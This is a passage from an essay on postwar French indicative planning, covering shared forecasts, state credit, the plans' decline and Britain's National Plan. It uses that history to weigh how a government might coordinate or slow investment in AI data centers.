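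A planner can also check whether a company intends to build what it reports. Building 6 gigawatts of capacity requires land, chips and a grid connection, and if the company's suppliers take part in the planning, they will know whether it has ordered them. At annual meetings, participants could also compare the previous year's reports with what each company built. A plan to train a new model would be much harder to check, because a company can switch chips it already owns from serving customers to training.

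### Everyone wrong together

Suppose demand will be 12 gigawatts, but nobody knows this. The four companies forecast 8, 10, 14 and 16, and each builds a quarter of what it forecasts. They build 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4 gigawatts, which adds up to 12. Each forecast was wrong, but the errors canceled out. If all four had adopted an official forecast of 16, they would have built 16 gigawatts, and 4 would have stood idle.

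The planner could average the companies' forecasts, which here also gives 12. This works if the companies forecast separately before they meet. It may fail if they agree on a figure together, because the boldest person can sway the others. Kindleberger compared the French meetings to a revivalist prayer meeting, which makes this a worry. The company that forecast 8 gigawatts would probably have left such a meeting believing a higher number.

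The French planners made large mistakes in both directions. The First Plan underestimated demand for electricity, which should have been one of the easiest things to forecast. Under the Second Plan, industrial output was supposed to rise by 30% but, by Massé's figures, rose by 46%. The forecasts for cars were also too low. In coal, the national coal company and the European Coal and Steel Community overestimated demand. Firms' freedom to depart from the plan, which Kindleberger thought a great virtue, is a safeguard against a bad forecast. But it works only to the extent that firms use it, and the more they depart from the forecast, the less it can coordinate their investment.

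Massé argued that demand for basic inputs is safer to forecast than demand for particular consumer products. Nearly every industry uses electricity, steel and cement, so if one buyer needs less than expected, another may need more. Nobody could predict four years ahead which new gadget the public would like, but factories can switch quickly from making one gadget to another. By this reasoning, a planner should forecast total demand for compute rather than which AI products will sell.

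The errors may not cancel for compute as they did for steel. If one AI product fails and another succeeds, total demand for compute may hardly change. But if businesses generally find AI less useful than they hoped, or models suddenly become far more capable, demand from nearly every customer moves in the same direction. The companies' own forecasts are also prone to these common errors because they rely on many of the same trends. A shared forecast might therefore add less common error in AI than in an industry where firms forecast independently.

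### Shocks and new technology

Pooling information can't reveal what nobody knows. Rolf Gocht argued in a German newspaper in 1963 that governments could determine only a few simple things in advance, such as how many children would reach school age. He thought even employment was too hard to predict, because it depended on migration, working hours, productivity and many other factors. Gocht concluded that the state should publish no forecasts and let each firm study the future at its own risk.

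Massé replied that it was better for firms to pool what they knew than to work from isolated and conflicting guesses. He said the plan's forecasts belonged to everyone who had helped make them, not just to the state. But he accepted that planners shouldn't present uncertain forecasts as certain. The uncertainty was hard to deny, because besides the influx from Algeria, the Fourth Plan had by then run into worldwide overcapacity in steel and an American recovery that pushed up commodity prices.

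Meade's answer was more systematic. He separated uncertainty about what other people in the market will do from uncertainty about the outside world, such as the weather or new inventions. A plan can reduce the first kind by bringing everyone's intentions together. For the second, he proposed a set of conditional plans, one for each course outside events might take. The participants would agree in advance on what prices and quantities to expect in each case, then watch to see which case they were in.

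If demand for data centers could turn out to be 8, 12 or 16 gigawatts, the four companies could each build 2 gigawatts now and prepare sites for 2 more. Each would add a gigawatt if an agreed measure of demand passed a first threshold, and another if it passed a second. This would avoid both a glut and a shortage, provided the extra gigawatts didn't take too long to build. Preparing sites that may never be used costs money, but much less than filling them with chips.

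But the number of cases grows very fast. With three possible levels of demand growth in each of five years, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible paths. If an efficiency breakthrough may also occur in any year, there are 6⁵ = 7,776. Massé compared a complete strategy to a chess player deciding how to answer every possible position before playing a single game. He also doubted that anyone could list all the possible events. This is a serious objection for AI, because nobody can list an invention that nobody has thought of.

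Massé's solution was to write part of the plan in ink and part in pencil. The commitments in ink were irreversible, and planners could revise the rest as events unfolded. For the Fifth Plan he introduced warning lights, which were critical levels of variables such as inflation that would prompt the government to act. The economist Vera Lutz, a former student of Friedrich Hayek, thought the effect was "to demolish the theoretical structure" Massé had built (quoted in Caldari 2024, *Uncertainty and Planning*). A plan that could change whenever circumstances did might not reduce much uncertainty.

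Lutz had a point, since a company can't easily change a data center once it is built. But a threshold announced in advance is more useful than a surprise revision, because companies can prepare for it. An AI planner could probably do little more than publish a short list of scenarios, with the figures that would show which one was happening.

Even this would be difficult, because progress in AI depends partly on how much compute the companies build, which is what the plan is trying to forecast. More data centers may lead to better models, which attract more customers, who need more data centers. Better efficiency could raise or lower demand, so a planner who forecast a technical breakthrough perfectly could still get the demand for data centers badly wrong. If each task comes to need half as much compute, demand for 12 gigawatts falls to 6 if people use AI as much as before, stays at 12 if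 they use it twice as much, and rises to 18 if they use it three times as much.

### One forecast or many

Lutz's deeper objection, in *Central Planning for the Market Economy* (1969), was that firms' forecasts don't naturally form a consistent whole when the future is uncertain. One steelmaker may expect a boom while another expects a slump. A plan that reconciles them is therefore a new opinion backed by the state, rather than a summary of what firms think. She thought that imposing a common view of the future could damage the market more than many older kinds of intervention. As Caldari explains, Lutz thought a common view was possible only if each industry behaved like a single firm, as it would in a cartel.

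She also accused the planners of confusing forecasts with targets, which the first four French plans treated as synonyms. Massé came to agree that the plan should distinguish them. He wanted targets for the state's own programs and a few private activities that drive the economy, and forecasts for everything else. The Fifth Plan made the distinction, but Lutz didn't think this solved the problem, since a plan that still contained targets for the economy was still directing the market.

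There is a good case for leaving forecasts dispersed. If four companies act on four different forecasts, the company with the most accurate one makes money and can expand, while the others learn that they were wrong. If they all act on the official forecast, nobody tests an alternative. This matters more when the future is hard to predict, as it is in AI. But learning by overbuilding is expensive when each experiment is a huge data center. Dispersed demand forecasts also don't solve Richardson's problem, which arises even when every firm forecasts demand perfectly.

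That suggests a way to meet much of Lutz's objection. Each company knows its own building plans better than anyone else, but no one knows what demand for AI will be in 2030. A planner could therefore publish the total of the building plans and list the companies' demand forecasts side by side without reconciling them. In the earlier example, the companies would see that together they were about to build 24 gigawatts and that their forecasts of demand ranged from 8 to 16. Even the most optimistic company would have reason to cut back, though the companies could still disagree about how much.

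Lutz thought that many competing firms could not reach a genuine common view. A handful of frontier developers may be able to, but they may also be able to form a cartel. Even publishing only the industry's planned total would reveal a good deal, because each company could subtract its own plan to find what its three rivals together intended to build.

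## The credit and pressure behind the French plans

A French steel company in 1947 was free to ignore the plan, but it would have had trouble building a mill without money from the state, because private investors could supply very little after the war. Firms therefore had a strong reason to follow the planners' figures whether or not they believed them. This pressure weakened during the 1950s, and the state didn't always use it to support the plan, so people still disagree about whether the plans worked by informing firms or by controlling their funding.

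### Who had the money

The first report of the Monnet Plan, in November 1946, put the cost of reconstruction and new investment for 1947–50 at 2,250 billion francs, slightly more than France's estimated national income for 1946. According to the historian Frances Lynch, repairs to war damage made up 49% of this, and the law required the government to pay for them in full. Another 9% was for modernizing the newly nationalized coal and electricity industries. The state was therefore responsible for more than half of the spending, even before it persuaded any private firms to invest.

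American aid supplied some of the money through *counterpart funds*. When the United States shipped coal to France under the Marshall Plan, France paid for it in francs, and the francs stayed in a French fund. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* explains that the American aid agency used such funds to direct investment into industries that were holding back the rest of the economy. Steel companies could get this money and other government funds only if they merged. Very little capital was available elsewhere for a small steelmaker that wanted to stay independent.

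Kindleberger reported that public funds and bank credit covered 61% of the steel industry's gross investment under the First Plan, but only 11% under the Third. Suppose a typical firm wants to build a mill for 100 million francs. Under the First Plan it has 39 million of its own, so it can't build anything close to that mill if officials and bankers dislike the project. Under the Third Plan it has 89 million and can build a slightly smaller mill without their help.

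The state was also a large investor itself, accounting at its peak for about half of France's gross investment. Public enterprises alone made 30 to 35%. This investment also influenced private firms' decisions. If the state electricity company had started work on several dams, a cement maker had good reason to expand even if it thought the rest of the plan was unrealistic.

### Steering the banks

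In December 1945 France nationalized its central bank, the Bank of France, and the four largest commercial banks. Before the war, French banks had mostly lent for a few months at a time, which suited a merchant buying stock but not a manufacturer building a factory. *Financing a planned economy* (Monnet, 2011) describes how the Bank of France changed this by agreeing to *rediscount* loans of one to five years, which let commercial banks exchange these loans for cash at the central bank. A commercial bank could then lend to a factory owner for five years without worrying that its depositors might want their money back in six months.

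It also meant that bankers preferred loans the Bank of France would accept. Every month the Bank's branches reported on business in their districts. These reports went to the National Credit Council, a body inside the Bank with members from ministries, industry and the banks. The Council compared them with national figures and sent bankers letters about which industries and regions needed loans. The letters were usually not binding, but bankers understood that following them guaranteed access to rediscounting.

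In practice the Bank seldom refused a loan, because it tried to influence bankers before they lent. This makes it hard to tell how much pressure there was, since a banker who followed advice out of fear would make the same loans as one who agreed with it. Many bankers probably did agree. Fradault points out in *France's plan and the part of the banking system* that bank representatives helped draft the plan's general outline before the banks examined firms' requests for equipment loans.

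Some measures were more forceful. The Council could make banks restrict their lending to particular firms. When the Bank limited credit to fight inflation, it exempted export loans, so manufacturers that sold abroad could keep borrowing when others couldn't. In 1965 the Bank began rediscounting seven-year housing loans because the government wanted more homes.

To find out where the credit went, Éric Monnet matched the Bank's records with corporate tax data for 49 industries from 1954 to 1974. Medium- and long-term loans tended to go to industries where extra capital was most productive (a correlation of 0.32), whereas short-term loans did not. The longer-term loans didn't go disproportionately to industries with many workers, which counts against the suspicion that the state was lending to protect jobs. But banks seeking a profit would also lend to productive industries, and Monnet accepts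 that nobody can cleanly separate the loans the state brought about from those the banks would have made anyway.

His estimate of the effect on investment is also uncertain. When an industry's medium- and long-term credit rose by 5% of its turnover, its investment grew about 1.5 percentage points faster per year. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so chance could produce an effect this large up to one time in ten even if the credit did nothing.

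The state could also restrict credit to slow the economy. In *Controlling Credit*, Éric Monnet estimates that the Bank's policies explain nearly half of the volatility in French credit, money, prices and production in these decades. The Bank relied mainly on lending limits rather than interest rates. But Monnet's earlier study found that these limits had no significant effect on credit to the largest industries, including steel, oil and electricity. The plan's priorities may have protected these industries, or banks may have put their biggest customers first. Either way, the state found it easier to slow the economy as a whole than to slow the large firms it worked with most closely.

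### Favors and threats

Price controls gave officials another way to influence investment. Suppose a steelmaker can produce a ton for 95 francs, the official price is 100, and a new mill would need a margin of 10 francs a ton to pay for itself. The firm won't build the mill at the official price, but it will if officials let it charge 105. Tax relief has a similar effect, because it lets the firm keep more of what the mill earns. In the 1950s the franc was overvalued, which made French goods expensive abroad, so the government offered exporters tax adjustments, easier credit and looser price controls. Without such help, many firms would have had little business reason to pursue the plan's export targets.

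A firm deciding whether to build a plant also had to worry that these favors would disappear before the plant opened. Firms reduced this risk by exchanging letters with the finance and industry ministries, in which both sides made promises about a specific project without signing a full contract.

Foreign companies could bring money from abroad, so the government had less control over their capital, but it could still refuse them permission to invest. It approved General Electric's investment in the French computer maker Machines Bull, and an investment in canning by the American food company Libby, only after discussion and changes to the terms. French officials justified this special attention by saying that credit, their main means of controlling French firms, didn't work on companies with their own capital. Kindleberger thought they overstated the point, since foreign investors usually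 raised much of their capital locally.

The harshest inducement was the threat of nationalization. The state already owned the coal mines, power stations and railways that the First Plan was meant to expand, but steel, cement and farm machinery were still privately owned. An owner who refused to modernize had to consider that the state might take the company. Kindleberger cited the French economist Alfred Sauvy's view that this threat was more potent than nationalization itself. The threat had ended by the time of the Second Plan. Cardim de Carvalho (2019), in *Economic Planning under Capitalism*, adds that many leading businessmen had collaborated with the German occupation and were in no position to oppose the new government.

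### When the state ignored its own plan

The Planning Commission controlled none of these inducements directly, so it had to persuade other parts of the government to use them, and often failed. It opposed a road tunnel under Mont Blanc and preferred a cheaper one at Fréjus, but the government overruled it. Early versions of the Fourth Plan made no provision for France's nuclear deterrent, which the government built anyway.

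State-owned companies could be just as independent. The director of Renault, which relied on the state for capital, said it was run like a private enterprise. Kindleberger wrote that some nationalized industries guarded their autonomy better than private firms did. When state-owned companies' investment matched the plan, it was partly because the planners had adopted the companies' own calculations, so it is unclear whether the companies were following the planners or the reverse.

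People also disagreed about the nationalized banks. Cardim de Carvalho quotes the British writers Hackett and Hackett, who observed in 1963 that nationalization had barely changed how the four deposit banks operated. They thought the authorities weren't using the banks very actively to achieve the plan's goals. But he also cites the economist Jean Bénard, who considered a strong sector of nationalized firms and banks essential for indicative planning. *Le secteur public au service de la politique d'expansion en France* (1964) likewise describes the public sector as giving the government many ways to act on the economy. These views are compatible if the state had a lot of power over investment but used only some of it for the plan.

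### Persuasion or control of capital

One explanation for why the plan worked is that its meetings and forecasts convinced firms that demand would grow, so they invested. The other is that firms needed capital and the state controlled most of it.

The history of the steel industry supports the second reading, at least for the early years. Small steelmakers had resisted change, and a forecast alone probably would not have persuaded them to merge. Kindleberger thought the plan's power over private business declined somewhat after 1958, as profits and the private capital market recovered, and rose again when profits fell in 1963–64. If the plan had worked only by informing firms, their finances should have mattered much less.

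But the French economy grew quickly in the early 1960s, when the state's control of capital was relatively weak. This suggests that growth by then didn't depend much on that control. Persuasion wasn't necessarily responsible either, since growth may not have depended much on the plan.

In *L'Industrie française face aux plans*, Harvard scholars John McArthur and Bruce Scott studied how the plans affected companies' strategies. They concluded that the plan had little direct influence, according to a review by Jouandet-Bernadat (1971). Dealings between company heads and the state were decisive, but the planning process played only a limited part in them. The reviewer found the evidence valuable but the conclusion unsurprising, since nobody who followed French planning closely had thought the plan was a set of orders.

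McArthur and Scott's account fits the evidence better than either simple reading. The state's control of capital and permits influenced firms, and under the First Plan it often pushed them in the direction the planners wanted. Officials kept bargaining with large companies later, but their agreements had less and less to do with the plan. A government that wanted to plan AI investment would therefore need both favors to offer and a way to make sure that the agencies granting them followed the plan.

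### What the US government holds over AI companies

The largest AI companies raise most of their capital privately, which makes them closer to French steelmakers under the Third Plan than under the First. The US government therefore can't stop them from building a data center by refusing a loan. But it has some influence over other things they need, including electricity, land, chips and permission to sell abroad.

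**Grid connections** are probably the closest equivalent to French credit in 1947, since a large data center usually can't open without one. Utilities and state regulators control most of them. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to speed up connections for very large users, and proposed faster treatment for those that agreed to use less power when the grid was short. Officials in postwar France also attached conditions to the favors they offered, but Wright's purpose was to get data centers running sooner.

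Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both also used **federal land** to encourage construction of AI data centers, though Biden used it to influence what kind of power companies built as well. In January 2025 Biden ordered the defense and energy departments to offer sites to companies that would also build enough clean power to supply their data centers. Trump revoked the order that July and told agencies to speed up permits. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for data centers and power plants.

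Federal loans and loan guarantees have mostly helped AI companies indirectly, through their electricity suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy. That month OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop for the industry's borrowing but soon withdrew the remark. The White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a bailout.

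A government could use similar inducements to slow AI. For example, it could reserve fast grid connections for companies that kept to an agreed schedule for training new models. This would work only on companies short of power, just as French credit worked only on firms short of money.

**Chip export licenses** have been the main means of slowing AI development, but they have targeted China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there. It has also bargained over the licenses, and in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. A Biden administration rule would have limited how much computing power large American cloud companies could place in many foreign countries, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Export licenses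 can therefore influence where American companies build abroad, but they give the government no direct control over chips that a company buys and uses in the United States.

**Procurement** has encouraged AI companies to develop military products. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These companies spend billions on data centers, so the threat of losing a contract gives the government limited influence over how fast they build. The threat can still be serious for other reasons. In early 2026 Anthropic and the administration went to court after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models, a dispute that had little to do with investment or pace.

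**Prerelease review** is the closest thing to a brake on American developers. Trump signed an executive order providing for the voluntary 30-day reviews on June 2, 2026, and companies agreed on the framework for them two months later. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that some in the industry had expected a longer period. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had refused to sign a previous version because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. The White House emphasized that the review was for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, not all new models.

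A review of this kind can delay a release by a month, but it does little to slow the growth of AI capabilities because the company can train its next model in the meantime. It may also give the government a less obvious form of influence. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary process but told O'Brien that the director of the National Security Agency had too much discretion over which models qualified. He worried that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was quarreling with, such as Anthropic.

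The threat of legislation that would change what AI companies build, or how fast, now depends on the Congress elected in the November 2026 midterms. That Congress doesn't sit until January 2027.

If Sauvy was right about nationalization, a law may influence companies before it passes. A developer might accept a voluntary limit on its training runs if it expects strict rules otherwise. French owners in 1946 had just watched the state take over the coal mines and the largest banks. AI companies, by contrast, have seen Trump repeal Biden's AI rules and reject an early draft of his own, so they may reasonably expect him to veto a law that would slow them down.

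## What the French plans achieved and why they lost influence

French output grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, and France had a plan for almost all of that time. Kindleberger rated French planning highly for growth but accepted that nobody could establish that the plans had caused it. There is good reason to doubt that they did, because West Germany and Italy grew at least as fast without anything like the French commissions, and French growth stayed fast for years after the planners had lost much of their influence.

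### Targets and outcomes

Most of the entries below come from Kindleberger. The outcomes for the last two plans rest on later national accounts.

| Plan | Main targets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | Modernize the basic industries | The worst bottlenecks disappeared |
| Second | Industrial output up 30% in four years | Output rose 46%, but foreign reserves had almost run out by 1957 |
| Third | Output up 20% and exports up 70% in four years; balance of payments restored in six | Growth fell to about 1%; devaluation and budget cuts restored the balance in nine months |
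| Interim | Growth of 5.5% a year, and 7.4% in industry | Rapid growth |
| Fourth | Growth of 5.5% a year | Labor ran short, wages rose sharply and the Treasury stepped in |
| Fifth | Growth of 5% a year | Slightly more than 5% a year, despite the general strike of 1968 |
| Sixth | Strong growth with low inflation | Strong growth until the 1973 oil shock, then high inflation and a recession |

The Second Plan beat most of its targets, some in half the time allowed, partly because the planners' forecasts had been too cautious. Machine tools fell short. As the economy expanded, imports grew faster than exports, and the government chose to continue the expansion rather than protect its foreign currency reserves. Planners had to deal with the consequences in the Third Plan.

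The Fifth Plan shows that meeting a growth target can be weak evidence that a plan worked. Average growth was slightly above the target, but it would be odd to credit the planners with that. Their plan did not allow for the general strike of May 1968, the large wage increases that followed, or the devaluation of the franc in 1969.

The Third Plan allowed six years to restore the balance of payments. In December 1958 the government adopted a program named after the economist Jacques Rueff, which devalued the franc, cut public spending and adjusted taxes, and the balance of payments recovered in nine months. The devaluation raised the price of a dollar from 420 francs to about 494. A machine that cost 420,000 francs to make could sell abroad for about $850 instead of $1,000, while a $1,000 imported machine cost a French buyer 74,000 francs more. Every exporter got this advantage at once, without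 a commission having to work out which industries could export more.

The comparison is a little unfair to the planners. They could not devalue the franc, so they had to plan around an exchange rate that made French goods too expensive. The Rueff program also came at a time of very slow growth, while the plan had promised to fix the balance of payments without giving up growth. But the slowdown was short and ended in 1960. Kindleberger thought sound monetary and budget policy might help planning more than planning helped it, and this episode supports his view.

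### France and its neighbors

The economist Angus Maddison estimated that output grew by 5.7% a year in West Germany and 5.6% in Italy between 1950 and 1973, compared with 5.1% in France and 2.9% in Britain. West Germany relied mainly on competitive markets, with some help from tax policy. The Allied occupation authorities were breaking up large German steel companies while French planners were pushing small French ones to merge. Italy had big state-owned companies but no equivalent of the modernization commissions. But West Germany had more to rebuild than France, and millions of refugees joined its labor force, so it would probably have grown faster in the 1950s under most policies.

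France looks better if the comparison starts later. *Innovation and Industrial Renewal in France in Comparative Perspective* (Amable and Hancké, 2001) puts annual growth for 1960–79 at 4.5% in France, 3.7% in West Germany and 2.4% in Britain. But West Germany had finished most of its rebuilding by 1960, and French planning had already started to decline for about three-quarters of the 1960–79 period.

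Growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources, gives a better idea of what a plan could have contributed. Economists add up the growth that should come from extra capital and extra labor, and attribute the remainder to better technology and organization. A common rule of thumb is that 1% more capital raises output by 0.3% and 1% more labor raises it by 0.7%, so that

growth of output = 0.3 × growth of capital + 0.7 × growth of labor + remainder.

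In Amable and Hancké's figures for 1960–79, French output grew by 4.5% a year. Capital grew by 5.1% a year, which accounts for about 1.5 points of that growth. Output per unit of labor grew by 4.9%, so the amount of labor fell by about 0.4% a year, which took away 0.3 points. Capital and labor together therefore account for about 1.2 points, leaving 3.3 points that they don't explain. The same calculation leaves 2.7 points for West Germany and 1.4 for Britain.

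French planners put most of their effort into investment, but Britain's capital stock grew by 4.9% a year, almost as fast as France's, so total investment can't explain why French output grew nearly twice as fast as Britain's. The planners' record looks better in manufacturing, where capital grew by 6.9% a year in France, 5.8% in West Germany and 4.0% in Britain.

In *La Croissance française* (1972), Carré, Dubois and Malinvaud did a much more careful calculation for France. They allowed for education, newer equipment and the movement of workers from farms to better-paid jobs, but about half of the growth remained unexplained. Éric Monnet pointed out that their analysis ignored finance. Directed credit was probably the state's strongest means of influence, so their results don't show whether the state sent capital to the right places.

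In 1963, John Despres took France's faster growth as proof that planning directed investment well, since France and Britain invested roughly the same share of their output. For example, if both countries invest 20% of output and France grows by 5% while Britain grows by 2.5%, France needs 4 francs of investment for each extra franc of yearly output, while Britain needs 8 pounds for each extra pound. Kindleberger replied that British firms might have been less efficient, as they seemed to be in railways and coal, or that the two countries might have wanted different goods. He thought it most likely that they used different technology.

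France began the postwar period far behind the leading countries in technology. A country in that position can grow quickly by buying machines and copying methods that already work elsewhere, and by moving people off small farms and out of small workshops. The plans probably helped with this, since they emphasized productivity and included special loans for it. But West Germany and Italy caught up too. Kindleberger also noted that planners can encourage technical progress but can't produce it at will or predict when it will come.

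Sicsic and Wyplosz, in *French Post-war Growth*, divide the postwar decades into four phases. Growth was strong in the 1950s, partly because France was catching up with foreign methods and replacing old equipment, and stronger still from about 1958 to 1973. It was much worse after the oil shock and no better in the 1980s. The best phase therefore began when France opened its economy to trade and continued for several years after planning had faded. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, likewise describes rapid growth with repeated crises in the early 1950s, and dates the move to a more market-based economy to the crisis of 1957–58.

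This seriously weakens the claim that the plans kept French growth going, but it is less damaging to the claim that they started it. An industry that modernized in 1950 because of the Monnet Plan would have been readier for foreign competition in 1960, and growth statistics can't separate that benefit from the benefit of trade.

### What firms did with the plan

The plan could work as a shared forecast only if firms knew what it said. In 1967 the national statistical institute, INSEE, asked firms about their use of the plan's forecasts. Carré, Dubois and Malinvaud found that only very big firms knew the detailed projections, though that may have been enough in steel or electricity, where a few companies did nearly all the investing.

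McArthur and Scott, whose study first appeared in 1969, found that the plan had little direct effect on companies' strategies. According to Jouandet-Bernadat, they also found that it had little influence on the selective measures officials used to steer particular industries and firms. Its most noticeable effects came through general economic policy, which changed the conditions in which all firms operated. They blamed a certain separation between planners and those who governed. They advised European countries to stop trying to plan every industry at every level, but not to give up planning altogether, because they thought those countries would lose control of their development if they returned to laissez-faire.

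The evidence from firms all dates from the 1960s, when the state controlled much less of their capital than it had under the First Plan. A steelmaker that ignored the plan in 1967 may well have paid close attention to it in 1948. A survey about forecasts would also miss some of the plans' influence, because the early meetings seem to have raised industrialists' expectations and spread new ideas among them even when they didn't believe the numbers. A manager who came back from a commission meeting determined to build a modern plant might truthfully have said, twenty years later, that the company never used the plan's projections.

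### Dating the decline

In *French Planning and Industrial Policy*, Estrin and Holmes (1983) judged that planning made a highly significant contribution to French industry until the mid-1960s and then declined for economic and political reasons.

French politicians noticed the change as it happened. In 1965 the finance committee of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, complained that the plans had become less rigorous as the methods for preparing them improved. It found general objectives in the Fifth Plan but no sign of will or of fundamental choices about how to use the country's resources. The Sénat's *Examen du Ve Plan* has a section on the weakening of the means of carrying out the plan, and another Sénat report that year described a shift from firm objectives to uncertain forecasts and government intentions.

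The 1973 oil shock came too late to explain a decline that dates from the mid-1960s. The Sixth Plan, which France adopted in 1971, had already given up trying to coordinate private firms' investment. Pisani-Ferry (2015), in *Growth Declines Are Often Abrupt*, recalls that the government was proud of its planning system in the 1960s, when France was catching up with the United States. The shock probably damaged that pride more than it damaged the system, which had little influence left by then. Amable and Hancké describe how quickly opinion changed in the late 1970s, when people began to see the large companies the state had favored as bloated bureaucracies. Boyer, in *Success and Misfortune of the French Industry*, argues that the vigorous state intervention that made postwar industrialization succeed also explains why French industry later struggled to adapt.

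Firms' growing ability to finance themselves came too early to explain the plans' loss of influence on its own. Steel companies were already paying for most of their own investment under the Third Plan, yet the Fourth Plan was the most ambitious of all. The state's loss of control over capital made the plan easier to ignore, but something else must have made firms want to ignore it.

### The Common Market

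The opening of trade fits the dates much better. France joined the Common Market in 1958 with West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The members began cutting tariffs on one another's industrial goods in 1959 and removed the last of them in 1968.

Suppose planners in a protected economy forecast sales of 100,000 refrigerators, 90,000 of them made in France. Appliance makers build factories to produce 90,000, and steelmakers and motor manufacturers plan to supply them. Then tariffs fall, and 40,000 of the 100,000 refrigerators French shoppers buy are Italian. The forecast of total demand was correct, but French factories sell only 60,000, a third fewer than planned, and their suppliers lose orders too. Something like this happened at the General Motors refrigerator plant at Gennevilliers, which closed in 1962 because of competition from Italian imports.

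Deleau and Malgrange report that McArthur and Scott objected to the plan's sector tables because they gave physical quantities, while in an open economy people switch between French and foreign goods as prices change. A planner would also have to forecast the costs and investment of foreign companies, such as Italian appliance makers, which had no seat on a French commission.

One answer was to plan for the whole Common Market. Massé wanted this, and so did Robert Marjolin, a French economist who became a vice president of the European Commission. Marjolin argued that planning presupposes an economy whose foreign trade is limited or can be restricted. If that is true, the planned area has to grow along with the market. But West Germany's government preferred markets, and the six member countries never jointly adopted anything like a French plan.

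Others thought French planning worked because of foreign competition. French businessmen and officials had similar backgrounds, and both tended to assume that companies in the same industry had common interests. The American economist John Sheahan and S. Wickham both thought this created a real danger that companies would agree to fix their market shares. Imports prevented this, because a company that settled for its agreed share would lose customers to a German or Italian rival. Sheahan also credited foreign competition with overcoming small steelmakers' resistance to modernization.

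Kindleberger noticed that most French officials argued strongly on both sides of the question of competition. Wickham treated the Common Market as a useful check on planning and, later in the same text, as an obstacle to it. Massé conceded the "tonic value of competition" but wanted to be able to tell where incentive ended and waste began. If both views were right, closing the borders to trade would make the plan's forecasts more accurate but cartels more likely, and opening them would do the reverse.

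### Complexity, politics and short-term policy

The First Plan covered six industries, and the Fourth had 22 vertical commissions. If every industry can buy from every other, six industries have 30 flows of goods between them and 22 have 462. Forecasting also becomes harder as an economy moves from coal and cement to goods whose designs change every few years. Estrin and Holmes thought the difficulty of regulating a complex industrial economy across the board reinforced a political change, in which the planners lost their place in the traditional French elite. Complexity grew gradually, so it can't explain why the decline came in the mid-1960s in particular, but it contributed to it, as trade did.

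Short-term economic policy had overridden the plan since at least 1958, and planning survived the first time. After the Treasury's stabilization measures of September 1963, however, the planners allowed for another override in the Fifth Plan, which included warning lights for growth, prices, foreign trade, investment and employment. The price light came on if French inflation over the previous year stayed more than one percentage point above inflation abroad for three months. Deleau and Malgrange explain that the Sixth Plan replaced these lights with ordinary indicators, which did not call for a nearly automatic response. By then the plan no longer strictly guided even the government's own annual policy.

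Consultation also broke down. All the main unions had approved the First Plan in January 1947, although one said it accepted this constraint "without joy". By the early 1970s, union representatives were leaving the modernization commissions. Chevallier, in *Les Formes Actuelles de l'Économie Concertée*, blamed the decline of planning largely on this crisis of consultation, because technical experts were really writing the plan and the commissions had become little more than advisory. During the debates on the Sixth Plan, members of parliament from both the majority and the opposition called it a catalog of intentions that nobody believed in any more. These events came several years after the decline began, so they look more like a consequence of it, since people had less reason to attend meetings about a plan that no longer settled much.

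Holmes (1987), in *France*, suggests a more flattering explanation. The postwar elite could direct industrial investment at first, but it used public procurement, controlled capital markets and nationalization to create large, independent companies in a market economy, and largely succeeded. Such companies have their own forecasters and bankers, as well as customers abroad, so they need a national plan much less than a small steelmaker did in 1947.

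The dates suggest that trade was the main cause of planning's loss of influence, while financial independence let firms act on their own view of the market. Planning never quite disappeared. Estrin and Holmes found that by the late 1970s it was again supplying information for policies to restructure industry, and the Socialist government elected in 1981 hoped to revive it. France replaced the Planning Commission with a research body in 2006.

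### Britain's National Plan

Britain tried to match France's results without the French state's control of credit. In 1961 the Conservative government, worried about slow growth, became interested in the French example. The Fabian Society's *Whatever will happen to the National Plan?* (1966) remarked that the Conservatives had discovered the French economic miracle and wrongly attributed it to planning. Labour won the 1964 election and set up a Department of Economic Affairs under George Brown. On November 3, 1965, Brown asked the House of Commons to welcome the new National Plan (Hansard, 1965).

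The plan's central figure was growth of 25% between 1964 and 1970. In *The Plan that failed*, Brunner (1967) guessed sarcastically that this figure was chosen because it sounded better than the alternatives. On this account, an earlier target of 4% a year had fallen into disrepute and 3.5% would have inspired nobody, but 3.8% a year could be presented as 25% over six years. Brunner had worked in the Treasury and was writing for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank.

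In early 1965 almost every sizeable British firm filled in a long questionnaire that closely resembled the French one. Firms had to forecast their output, investment and employment up to 1970 on the assumption that the economy would grow by 25%. Their answers therefore couldn't provide much independent evidence that such growth was likely.

Brunner thought the growth assumption was little use to firms anyway. Even a manufacturer who knew exactly how fast national income would grow wouldn't know how much of it people would spend on a given product. Real income rose by 15 or 16% in both 1951–57 and 1957–63. Over the same periods, spending on cars rose by 260% and then 144%, while spending on cinemas fell by 37% and then 52%. The questionnaire also gave firms no guidance on taxes, tariffs, the exchange rate or whether Britain would join the Common Market, all of which mattered more to many of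 them than the growth rate.

Firms also had to guess what their competitors would do. They had a reason to be optimistic, because rivals might see their answers and no company wanted to admit that it expected to lose market share. If five firms each hold 20% of a market and each forecasts a share of 22%, their forecasts add up to 110%. The questionnaire had no question about how confident firms were, so the planners could not tell definite plans from vague hopes.

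Brunner objected even more to officials trying to reconcile the answers, because adjusting rivals' investment so that capacity exactly matched demand could easily become market sharing. Some of the industries that supported the plan most eagerly had already been in trouble with the Monopolies Commission. Brunner added that a little surplus capacity is useful because it makes firms look for new customers and keeps prices down.

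The plan lasted less than a year. In July 1966 the government cut spending and restricted credit to defend the pound, which made 25% growth impossible. It still had to devalue the pound in November 1967, and it closed the Department of Economic Affairs in 1969. Output in 1970 was well short of the target.

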